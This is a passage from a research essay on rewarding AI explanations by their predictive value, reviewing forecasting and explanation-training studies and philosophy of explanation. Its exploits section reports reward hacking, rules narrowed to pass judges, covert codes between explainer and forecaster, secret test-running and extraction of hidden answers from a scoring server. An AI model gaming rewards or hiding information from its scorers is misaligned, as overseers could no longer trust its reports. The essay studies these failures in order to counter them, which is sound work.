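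Such forecasters may not need to be large. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on results from public leaderboards matched or beat frontier models at a similar task. It proposes them as reward models for research agents, but doesn't measure how much they would help choose ideas.

### Learning from records of past experiments

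Agents that run their own experiments build up records, which help a great deal in predicting the results of new experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine environments, which had taken about 172,000 hours on high-end processors. Each environment has a standard recipe, for example one for training a small language model, and each experiment changes something in it, such as the optimiser or the mix of data. Claude Opus 5 read the recipe and the proposed change, with or without records of other experiments, and predicted the gain, giving a single number and no explanation.

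For comparison, the researchers gave the same records to two simple statistical methods. Nearest neighbours uses the typical gain of the most similar past experiments as its prediction, and ridge regression fits a weighted sum of each change's features. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. The columns cover different sets of five environments, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

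| Forecaster | Records from the same environment | Records from other environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Records from the same environment raised the correlation by 0.27. They also helped more than extra reasoning did. In one environment, raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest without records improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. With records, the correlation was 0.89 even at the lowest setting. Across 13 models, the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them.

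Wang and colleagues tested whether records from some language models help predict how changes will affect another. They took five small models with different designs and training recipes, and predicted the effects of 71 changes to each one from records of the other four. They left those changes and close copies of them out of the records. The ranking of the effects improved for all five models, although for two of them the improvement was small enough to be chance. Predictions of the effects' sizes improved less, with the average error falling by only about 7% and rising for one model. All five models had between 100 and 200 million parameters, so we can't tell from these results whether experience with small models helps predict what will happen in large ones.

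Similar cases can be misleading. Switching to an optimiser called Muon or a close relative had helped in most environments, so nearest neighbours predicted that a Muon variant would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 on the study's measure. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Claude, without any records, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035. Claude may have reasoned that Nanochat already had the benefit of Muon, but it gave only the number, so we can't tell.

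A forecaster that has seen many past results can seem to understand experiments better than it does. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict what a program would print, including error messages and the final validation score. The training data was 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 machine-learning tasks. On 1,700 new programs, the model predicted the score to within 5% in 78.1% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the best of the much larger models that were only prompted. But copying the score of the most similar program in the training data was right 55.6% of the time, which would close 37 of the 60 percentage points between the two models. The new programs were for the same 17 tasks, so knowing the normal scores for each task helps a lot.

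Experience also goes out of date when the experiments change. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to language models, using a forecaster's predictions as the reward. They estimated that running all 25,600 proposals needed for training would cost over $16 million, so they gave GPT-6 Sol the records of 100 real experiments and had it predict the gain from each proposal instead.

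At first, the forecaster correctly picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. Training then pushed the proposals towards whatever the forecaster overrated. For example, it wrongly expected one change to Nanochat's optimiser to help, and proposals of that type grew from 30% to 79% of all Nanochat proposals. With the same 100 records, the forecaster's accuracy eventually fell to 37%, worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed at 61% or above when the researchers periodically ran the proposals it rated highest and added the results to its records. Lin and colleagues did not use explanations, but a correct one might have stayed accurate for longer, because it should apply to proposals unlike any in the records.

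### Forecasts for the wet lab

In chemistry and biology, agents rarely have hundreds of records of nearly the same experiment. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the full set-up of a group of real experiments, such as thirteen versions of a reaction that differed in one additive, and asked them to rank the experiments by the measured result. The agents had up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, but were not allowed to use the original study or results from experiments of the same type. The benchmark has 100 public tasks from 85 recent papers and 16 private tasks from unpublished experiments. The paper tested thirteen configurations, each with a model, an agent program and an effort setting.

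On the public tasks, average rank correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.48. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest but refused 56 of the tasks for safety reasons. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.43 at medium effort. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Twelve of the thirteen configurations also did better than chance on the private tasks, and the exception had completed only two of them. No model could have had access to those results, so the agents have some real ability to forecast.

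That ability varies widely between tasks. On a private task to rank battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, all thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95. On another private task, to rank electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they withstand, none of the twelve configurations that completed it scored above 0.07.

Much of the agents' success may come from a few simple assumptions that the models share. One, which Tu and colleagues describe as a monotone prior, is that the result will steadily rise or steadily fall as temperature or concentration increases. In 95 groups of experiments that differed in such a condition, a quarter of the agents' rankings followed the condition almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. The configurations also agreed with one another (0.52) much more than with the measurements (0.33).

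This assumption would be right more often in everyday laboratory work than in the benchmark, because the researchers tried to leave out series in which the result rises or falls steadily. In everyday work, a forecaster that relied on the assumption would look more skilful, and any explanation attached to its forecasts would look better too.

On some tasks, having the right idea about what controls the result made a large difference. Thirteen agents ranked eight light-emitting molecules by how efficiently they glow, and all of them ran long quantum-chemistry calculations. Five ranked the molecules by the processes that drain energy before it can leave as light, and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked them mainly by how strongly they emit, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. On another task, ten agents ranked a strain sensor's response in order of temperature and scored 0.22 or −0.22.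 Claude Opus 5.5 modelled the contacts between grains in the sensor's film, concluded that 900°C would come last, and scored 0.98. Part of that score was luck, since its report described the other three temperatures as nearly tied.

Tu and colleagues chose these cases because the scores differed so much, so they show only that understanding can improve scores, not how often it does. Across all the public tasks, no method of calculation was associated with detectably better scores. GPT-6 Astra ran nearly five times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort and did no better. The agents also had to submit a report of their work, but the grader scored only the ranking. In 63 of the reports, the agent predicted its score, and these predictions were almost unrelated to the actual scores (a correlation of 0.13).

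### Plausible mechanisms and poor forecasts

A model can also be good at suggesting mechanisms and poor at predicting results. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Some questions described a goal and asked which of four approaches would achieve it by a certain date. On advances from after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 answered 79.2% of these correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Other questions asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, and mixed real findings with altered versions that had not come true. On these, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time and the best model 52.6%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

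Asking which approach will work reveals that one of them does, so the model only has to find a likely reason for a known success, which is close to accommodation. The model has no result to work back from when asked whether the advance will happen. One question was about a real finding that a new kind of drug strengthens pain relief from opioids in mice without worsening the opioids' side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 rejected this as too novel and narrow to be likely, then accepted an altered version in which the pain relief did not improve.

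These results are weaker evidence about forecasting a planned experiment than the percentages suggest, because whether an advance happens also depends on who tries, with what money, and whether a leading journal publishes it. GPT-5.4 did no better on yes-or-no questions about events from before its training data ended, so its errors can't come only from not knowing the future. The questions do seem answerable, since people given the same background material as GPT-4o were right 73.0% of the time on 100 advances in AI, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is an old model, and some participants may have remembered an event even though Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised.

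### When the explainer makes the forecasts

All this matters for a reward because the simplest design has one agent do everything. It studies a training method, writes an explanation, forecasts a held-out ablation and earns credit for accuracy. Suppose that a baseline forecaster who has read only the description gives the actual result a probability of 50%, and the agent gives it 80%. The agent gains 0.68 bits. But suppose that the agent would have said 78% from its experimental records alone, without writing any explanation. The gain then has two parts:

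log2(0.80 ÷ 0.50) = log2(0.78 ÷ 0.50) + log2(0.80 ÷ 0.78)

0.68 bits = 0.64 bits from the records + 0.04 bits from the explanation

About 95% of the credit comes from experience. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is realistic, because experimental records alone raised the rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77 without any request for an explanation. An agent that had run those experiments could have attached any explanation to its forecasts and improved them by the same amount.

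Training on such a reward would not correct this, and might even make the forecasts depend less on the explanations. An agent that bases its forecast on its own explanation loses reward whenever the explanation is wrong. It can avoid that loss by forecasting from experience and writing an explanation it doesn't use. Wen, Si and colleagues found a gap between training on results alone (77%) and training on self-written reasoning (48%), which suggests that the incentive to do this could be strong, at least for a model whose reasoning starts out poor. These studies did not test whether agents would learn to do it.

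### Keeping experience out of the score

A separate forecaster, as in *Predictive Credit*, keeps the explainer's unwritten knowledge out of the score, but a second model is less independent than a second person might be. If current models share a monotone prior, a forecaster's predictions may not follow a correct explanation that implies a trend will reverse, and the explanation will then score too low. If the predictions do follow it, the explanation will score high, because the baseline gave the reversal a low probability. Using several forecasters from different companies would help only where their assumptions differ.

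Another remedy is to have the forecaster predict twice, with the explainer's records both times but the explanation only once, so any improvement must come from the explanation. The baseline has to use the same forecaster, not a simpler substitute. With records from other environments, nearest neighbours reached a correlation of 0.36, while Claude reached 0.63 with no records at all. If Claude's forecasts with an explanation were compared with those of nearest neighbours, the explanation could get credit for a 0.27 difference in correlation that was there without it.

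This baseline undervalues explanations that summarise the records well. If the forecaster can find the same pattern in 320 experiments by itself, the explanation gets no credit, although it would be valuable to a person who can't read them all. An explanation may also have little room to improve the forecasts. In the environment where Claude did best, it reached a correlation of 0.90 from records alone. The comparison is more informative in settings the records don't cover. Records from other environments raised Claude's correlation by only 0.10 on average, which leaves more for a good explanation to add.

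The strictest remedy is to derive the predictions from the text alone. This works best when the explanation is a formula or a program, because anyone can then calculate what it implies. When the explanation is in words, the forecaster has to set aside what it knows, and an instruction to do so may not be enough. Tu and colleagues told agents not to use any results they remembered from the experiments, and to report any they noticed themselves remembering. Agents reported such memories in 42% of the scored runs. Those agents scored no better, but the rule did not stop them from remembering. Deriving everything from the text also penalises short explanations that leave out common knowledge, such as the need to retune the step size after changing the optimiser.

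To check whether the forecaster is using the explanation, a scorer can reverse the mechanism it claims and ask for a new forecast. The forecast should move in the direction the reversed explanation implies, and the experiment can then show which version was right. If the forecast doesn't move, the original explanation contributed nothing to it, even if the forecast was accurate.

A separate forecaster could combine these remedies by predicting each experiment four times: from the description alone, with the records, with the records and the explanation, and with the records and the reversed explanation. Wang and colleagues paid about $0.39 for each of Claude's forecasts and estimated the computing cost of a typical experiment at $127, so four forecasts would add little more than 1% to that cost.

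## What happens when models are trained on such scores

Forecasts that need so few resources could be used as a training reward. The closest evidence on the effects of such a reward comes from studies that train language models to explain their own behaviour or people's choices. None of these studies rewards an explanation for predicting the result of an ablation of a research method or where the method will transfer. One study trains a model to run and interpret experiments in simulated laboratories, but its reward depends on the model's decisions, not on an explanation.

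Some of this evidence may not carry over to research. Researchers can test how a model responds to an edited prompt just by running the model again, so they can collect tens of thousands of results for training. A typical machine-learning experiment costs $127, so 40,000 results would cost about $5 million. The causes of a model's answer are also simpler, since a single phrase in the prompt can account for it, whereas a training method works through thousands of small changes to a network.

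Training a model to explain research results is in one respect easier than training it to explain itself. Training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, so its explanations can go out of date while it is still learning to give them. But an ablation of a training method gives the same result however much the explainer changes.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts another answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought often leaves out what really determined the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a forecaster predict how the model would answer a second question. Their method has five steps:

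1. Write pairs of questions. In one version, the first question contains a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the second is the same question without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking about the least instead of the most.
2. Have the model answer both questions, and keep its reasoning on the first.
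3. Give a forecaster the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer to the second. A baseline forecaster gets the same material without the reasoning.
4. Where the forecaster fails, have the model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the forecaster succeeds.
5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. Then return to step 2, for up to six rounds.

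For each piece of reasoning, they compare the two forecasters:

benefit = forecaster correct (1 or 0) − baseline forecaster correct (1 or 0)

The benefit is 1 if the reasoning made the difference and −1 if it misled the forecaster. It determines the weight R of each training example, and the training then minimises

loss = −R × log(probability of successful reasoning) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − probability of unsuccessful reasoning)

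The reward is therefore a predictive gain, measured separately for each question. Hase and Potts kept only related questions on which the model and the forecaster disagreed about the right answer, so the forecaster couldn't succeed just by giving its own answer.

For the planted cues, the forecaster has to tell whether the cue changed the model's answer. If cues seldom work, it could be right most of the time by always saying no, so the researchers combined two rates:

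G-mean = √(share of influenced answers it detects × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

The main reported gain was 35 points, and gains on the four main datasets ranged from 31 to 48 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the forecaster detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The baseline forecaster hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning.

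In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving for the morning, and the prompt includes the user's opinion that the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, noted that opinion but answered no on the grounds that the matter was minor, without saying that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it still answered no, but it admitted that it was deferring to the user. It reasoned that the answer should be yes, then said that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective.

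The related questions brought a gain of only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from better reasoning. More consistent answers are easier to predict without any reasoning, so the baseline forecaster improved too. On the other two datasets, the reasoning's contribution grew, from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 on the other.

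The improvement also did not extend to cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. These cues changed the answers of another model, Qwen3-235B, almost as often as persuasive ones did (18% versus 22%), but training raised the forecaster's score on them only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on persuasive cues. Training on either planted cues or related questions did not help with the other.

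The model may therefore have learned to make one kind of statement, that a remark in the prompt changed its answer, and to judge well when to make it. This skill extended to cues the model had never seen. But ablations of a research method differ widely in what they change, so explaining a method is more like answering the related questions, and the 2-point gain is probably the better guide to how much training would help.

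With rewriting, the model reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, compared with more than ten hours for training on the reward alone. Training on the reward alone also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged. In research, however, rewriting an explanation until it implies a known result is accommodation. It did little harm in this experiment because the researchers had planted the cue and knew what an honest explanation had to mention. But an agent trained on rewritten explanations of its own ablations could learn to rationalise the results.

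### Learning to predict and learning to explain

Experiments with planted cues are little help in explaining behaviour whose cause nobody knows in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to find such causes by experiment. It runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on it. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour then occurs. A complete investigation costs $1 to $2.

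In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses got the range wrong. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, only 1 of 30 responses was wrong. With the names upper and lower, which also suggest limits, the error occurred 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script made no difference.

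Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed the rate by at most 15. Edits whose answer is no are harder to rule out than random ones, because the investigator had thought each of them worth testing.

They first used the questions to test three interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity and describe it in words. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effect of each edit from the conversation alone, or with up to five uses of one tool. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely a causal link between them. For one tool,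 a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Without that link, the forecasting model had to guess which of the features mattered.

The same investigations then served as training data in two ways. In the first, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned to answer the yes-or-no questions about their own behaviour, from about 37,000 and 40,000 examples respectively. Both improved substantially on new investigations, including some whose prompts came from a different source, and ranked the edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8.

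The models also got better at predicting the effect of planted cues, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that its answer would have been different if the user had not given an opinion. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model still predicted it too rarely, in only 11% of the true cases.

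Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size learned to predict each other as accurately as they predicted themselves, so they don't seem to have learned through introspection. They probably learned how such models generally respond to prompts, much as a forecaster learns from records of past experiments.

In the second kind of training, the models learned to write the investigator's report, which lists the causes of a behaviour, the experiment supporting each cause, and the hypotheses that failed. Five forecasters, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the effects of edits with and without the models' own explanations. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of the forecasters, while those from the trained models helped the weakest but made the strongest less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models misled the strongest forecasters by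 confidently describing specific edits and their effects, often incorrectly.

The larger model's accuracy at identifying whether a planted cue had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. When the cue was the user's opinion, it attributed its answer to that opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it had not.

Both kinds of training drew on the same investigations, but only training to predict worked reliably. A research agent rewarded for accurate forecasts could likewise become a better forecaster without becoming any better at explaining. Scoring with a weak forecaster would have rewarded the trained explanations, while scoring with a strong one would have penalised them. A scorer should therefore use a forecaster at least as capable as the people or models who will rely on the explanation, even though a strong forecaster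 has less to gain from reading it.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't reward explanations for their predictions, so the contrast does not show that doing so fails. Their models imitated reports that the researchers expected to be partly wrong in many cases, while the yes-or-no answers came from measurements. A reward based on a strong forecaster's accuracy would have penalised the false claims. There is also some evidence that the models learned more than the forecasters could use. When a behaviour had one clear trigger, the trained models named that trigger more often, although the same system had produced both the training data and the test.

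### Rewarding predictions of people's choices

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, did reward predictions directly. Their model, Qwen-2.5-7B, learned to predict how people choose between gambles, such as $27 for certain or a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. It wrote out its reasoning and then estimated the share of people who would choose each option. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

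reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing option B − actual share choosing option B|

After training on 13,102 problems, the model predicted choices in 1,462 new ones with a mean squared error of 0.0148, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. A copy trained to predict directly, without reasoning, had an error of 0.0144, a difference well within chance. A model can therefore predict these choices equally well without explaining them. This is still a better result than in the study by Wen, Si and colleagues, where training on self-written arguments left the model near chance.

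The reasoning reflected the data. During training, the model referred more and more often to psychological factors and biases. When the researchers replaced the human choices with those of an artificial chooser that maximised its average payoff, the reasoning changed to match. But the same model wrote both the reasoning and the forecasts, so the accuracy figures alone can't show how much the forecasts depended on the reasoning.

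*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses five small, separate networks to predict what people will decide after reading a text and an explanation of it. Trained on about 21,000 decisions, the networks predict individual decisions with 71.0% accuracy, close to the 72.9% possible without knowing who is deciding. Their predictions supply the reward for training the explainer, which avoids asking new people about every explanation, but the explainer also learns from the networks' mistakes.

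### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

A reward for agreement between an explanation and a behaviour goes up if either one changes. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tried both, separately and together:

loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

With λ = 0, only the explanations change to match the behaviour. With λ = 1, only the behaviour changes to match the explanations.

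Their first experiment changed only the explanations, and could score them exactly. Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate 100 biased coins by writing out sequences of heads and tails. For half the coins it never saw the bias stated, and although it could produce realistic sequences for them, it couldn't say what the bias was. The researchers then rewarded it for stating a chance of heads b that made its own sequences probable. In bits per flip,

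reward = share of heads × log2(b) + share of tails × log2(1 − b)

The model is scored with the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives an accurate statement the highest score. If the model writes 70 heads in 100 flips, it scores −0.88 by stating 0.7, −1.00 by stating 0.5 and −1.10 by stating 0.9. On ten coins not used in this training, the R² between the stated biases and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average every time. A model that had learned the true biases of the 90 other coins reached 0.62.

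The second experiment used explanations in words. The same model stated, for example, which requests about discrimination it would refuse, and separately responded to such requests. Eight copies of the model, prompted with conflicting moral views, judged whether each response followed the stated rule, and their average verdict was the main reward.

To test the result with an outside forecaster, Pres and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without its stated rule. They measured the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

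normalised gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In another test, Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse according to its rule, and the researchers counted how many it refused.

| What the training changed | Normalised gain | Expected refusals that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |
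| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |

Training the explanations made them much more useful to Gemini. Training the behaviour made the model safer: attacks using a standard set of harmful requests succeeded 0.5% of the time instead of 15%. But after this training, Gemini predicted less accurately with the rules than without them, even though the judges' scores had improved. The reward can therefore rise while the explanations become less informative to an outsider.

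A research agent can't change the result of an ablation, but it usually chooses which method to propose. It could therefore raise its score by choosing methods that are easy to predict, such as one with a single dominant component whose removal ruins the result. It would avoid methods whose parts interact, even if they worked better. Pres and colleagues warn that their training may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. Their model's scores on general knowledge tests changed by no more than about two points, but that is little evidence that an agent would still find the best training method.

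Measuring the gain over a baseline removes part of this incentive, because the baseline also predicts the obvious results. But it creates an incentive for an agent to build an arbitrary quirk into its method, such as a component that switches itself off above a certain batch size, and then earn credit for explaining it. The baseline forecaster would miss the quirk unless the description included the code.

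It is safer to choose the method first, by its measured result, and then train only on explanations of that method. Zhu and colleagues' training procedure, in which the model made 12 attempts at each problem and each attempt's reward was compared with the average of the 12, could be adapted to do this. If all 12 attempts explained the same fixed method, an easy method would raise every reward equally and give the agent no advantage.

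### Training in simulated laboratories

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026), the closest work on science itself, trains a model to carry out experiments. In one kind of simulated laboratory, the model receives a claim about a treatment, the data behind it and a budget. It analyses the data, decides whether the claim holds, runs a replication and gives a final decision. A program accepts the attempt only if every decision follows from the right analysis. The reward is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 otherwise.

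Training a nine-billion-parameter model on eight attempts in each of 384 such laboratories raised its success rate in 30 new ones from 22% to 72%. So a model can learn a procedure for testing claims from a strict reward, at least when the environment's designer knows the correct procedure and can check each step.

The skill did not carry over well to other tasks. In a task about comparing two measuring instruments, the success rate stayed near 13% unless the training included that task. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.61, but only because the model finished more of the problems in the required format. On the problems it answered both before and after training, its accuracy was about 64% both times. The results come from one training run per condition and were reported in a preprint from the company that licenses the environments.

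### Exploits and countermeasures

Models have already learned to make safe predictions in training. When Pres and colleagues rewarded agreement alone, their models often gave "be safe" as the rule for every kind of request, and a judge can reconcile that rule with almost any response. The researchers then asked for concrete criteria and used judges with conflicting views, who should disagree about a vague rule. These changes work only if the test cases include some refusals. Qwen3-8B refuses so rarely that a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

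For research agents, the equivalent is to test methods where they fail as well as where they work, and to credit only gains over the baseline. Lorup's method of screening environments could help choose the questions. A difficulty level enters the main collection only if a scripted reasoner solves at least 75% of a sample and the best plausible strategy without reasoning solves at most 25%. A scorer could similarly drop ablation questions that the baseline forecaster already answers well.

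Selective submission has appeared in a milder form, in which an explainer avoids a question by narrowing its claim. Hase and Potts, Karvonen and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all set the questions themselves, so their models couldn't leave any out. But in one Self-CTRL example, a user asks for a company policy that gives the AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. Before training, the model wrote the policy, and the judges found this inconsistent with its rule. After explanation training it still wrote the policy, but its rule for requests about human control of AI now prohibited only instructions for hacking credit card systems, suicide methods and physical harm. All eight judges accepted this, although they had been told to reject a rule that addressed a different topic.

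A research agent could do the same by stating that its method fails when the step size is a thousand times too large. That would be true but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to use the method. Narrowing can also distort a test that takes its questions from the explanation. Gemini wrote the requests in the refusal test from the model's own rules, and a rule about extreme harms leads to requests that almost any model would refuse, so the 92% may be too high. The normalised gain of 0.81 is better evidence because the 400 requests did not depend on the rule. Having someone else write the questions before seeing the explanation prevents this distortion.

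Counterfactual Simulation Training allows explanations to contain the answer by design. The model in the doughnut example wrote that it would otherwise have said yes, which is what the forecaster had to predict. This is legitimate when the question is whether a remark changed the answer, but it shows that the reward doesn't distinguish a reason from a stated result. The explainer could also pass the answer covertly, using innocent-looking wording as a code that the forecaster understands. These results neither show nor rule out such a code. Deleting the sentences that state outcomes removes openly stated answers. To counter codes, a scorer could have another model paraphrase the explanation before the forecaster reads it, which should keep the reasons and destroy most codes.

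An explainer could also run the test in secret and present the result as a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues let their forecasters read the target model's internal activity but not change its prompts or internals, because a forecaster with that ability might run the experiment itself. Their study therefore doesn't show whether any of the models would have tried. Some agents probably would, since the automated researchers in Anthropic's experiment extracted hidden answers from the scoring server. The scorer can guard against this by locking the explanation before drawing the tests at random, then running them where the agent has no access. It should also keep a record of everything the agent runs. A secret training run would show up in that record because of the computing time it takes, whereas a secret prompt edit takes almost none.

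The same records can show when an agent skips experiments it should have run. In another study, Lorup trained a model on successful attempts, mostly the model's own, at puzzles about cause and effect. In some puzzles, the model had to find the joint effect of two changes, which it could measure by making the changes or guess from existing data. It answered without an intervention in 5 of 23 attempts before training and 19 of 24 afterwards, while its overall success rate hardly changed. The guesses were close enough to be accepted in 7% to 16% of cases, and training on successful attempts reinforced these lucky guesses. Lorup recommends training only on successes in which the agent ran the relevant experiment.

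Finally, the explainer and the forecaster may adapt to each other. Pres and colleagues give partial evidence of this. Behaviour training improved agreement as scored by judges built on the same Llama model, but it did not make the rules useful to Gemini. They suggest that the rules were still vague and that different models interpreted them differently. The trained model had apparently learned to follow its judges' interpretation.

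Keeping the forecaster fixed prevents it and the explainer from developing a private code, but the explainer can still exploit the forecaster's errors, as the model that Lin and colleagues trained to write proposals did. Regularly adding new experimental results to the forecaster's records limited the damage in their study. Whoever scores the explanations can also keep one forecaster out of training, preferably one from a different company, and stop trusting the reward when explanations that improve the training forecaster's predictions no longer improve the other forecaster's.

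## Whether accurate prediction amounts to explanation

Keeping one forecaster out of training helps catch explanations that exploit another forecaster's errors, but it does not catch an explanation that makes correct predictions from a false mechanism, as the coding agents' account of muons and electrons did at ten metres. Whether those agents explained anything depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science disagree about how closely explanation is tied to prediction.

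### Explanation as derivation

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain an event by deriving it from laws of nature and facts about the circumstances. An astronomer explains an eclipse by deriving it from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the Earth, moon and sun. Before the eclipse, the same derivation would have been a prediction. Hempel concluded that explanation and prediction share one structure and differ only in timing, so any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if given earlier. He also suggested, more tentatively, that any adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. If so, a score for held-out predictions would measure explanation directly.

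A flagpole is the standard counterexample. Its shadow obeys a simple law:

shadow length = height of the pole ÷ tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

With the sun at 45°, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. We can also derive the height from the shadow. This derivation is just as valid and predicts the height just as well, yet nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow. Similarly, a sudden fall in a barometer's reading is a good sign of a storm but doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

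Research agents could easily produce explanations that predict well but name the wrong cause. Suppose an agent notices that training runs whose loss falls quickly in the first hundred steps end with better models, and it concludes that its method works because of this early progress. A forecaster could use that claim to predict new runs better than the baseline, without copying any answers. But if cleaner data causes both the early progress and the better model, lowering the early loss in some other way won't improve the final model.

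Some explanations don't allow a confident prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out that untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, a form of brain damage, although most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. Scoring probabilities handles this case fairly well. If knowing about the infection raises the estimated chance of paresis from 0.1% to 10%, the explanation gains log2(100) = 6.6 bits for each patient who develops paresis and loses only 0.15 bits for each one who doesn't. Barometers, which predict storms without explaining them, are a greater problem for the proposal, because no scoring rule can distinguish them from explanations if every test merely observes more of the same cases.

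### Explanation as what would happen under an intervention

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the account of explanation that best suits the proposal. Woodward holds that an explanation must let us work out how the outcome would have differed if the factors it names had been different. The changes he has in mind are interventions, which alter one factor and affect the outcome only through that factor.

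This deals with both counterexamples. Making the pole taller would lengthen its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by waiting for the sun to sink wouldn't change the pole's height. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring a storm. The agent's claim about early progress fails if someone speeds up the early steps and the final model stays the same.

An ablation is an intervention on one part of a training method. If Woodward is right, an explanation of the method consists largely of claims about what such interventions would do. Someone who uses the explanation to predict an ablation's result and then runs the ablation is therefore checking the explanation itself, not just something that follows from it.

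However, an ablation can change more than the researcher intended, for example by making the network smaller. Woodward also allows an explanation to hold over a limited range of changes, and he considers it deeper if the range is wider. By this standard, a list of ablation results explains a little, since it gives the effect of each ablation listed, but it contains no information about any other change.

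The muon example shows why the choice of intervention matters. The agents attributed the difference in their measure to a sharper burst of early light from electrons, not to the greater total amount of light. A test at ten metres could have compared events with equal amounts of light. The difference should have remained if the agents were right, but shrunk or reversed under the true account.

### Unification, understanding and discipline

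Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that science explains by repeatedly using a few patterns of argument to derive many different facts. Newton's laws explain the fall of an apple partly because the same reasoning also covers the tides and the moon's orbit. An explanation written for a single training method could predict the results of all that method's ablations and still fall short of Kitcher's standard because it doesn't unify different facts.

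A score can partly measure whether an explanation meets Kitcher's standard by testing the same few sentences on many methods and datasets. The class-imbalance explanation of Adam's advantage would gain points because it applies to text, barcoded digits and photographs, and lose points because Adam also had an advantage on DNA data, where token frequencies are nearly equal. But Kitcher's standard depends on everything else we accept, so scoring explanations one at a time can't fully capture it.

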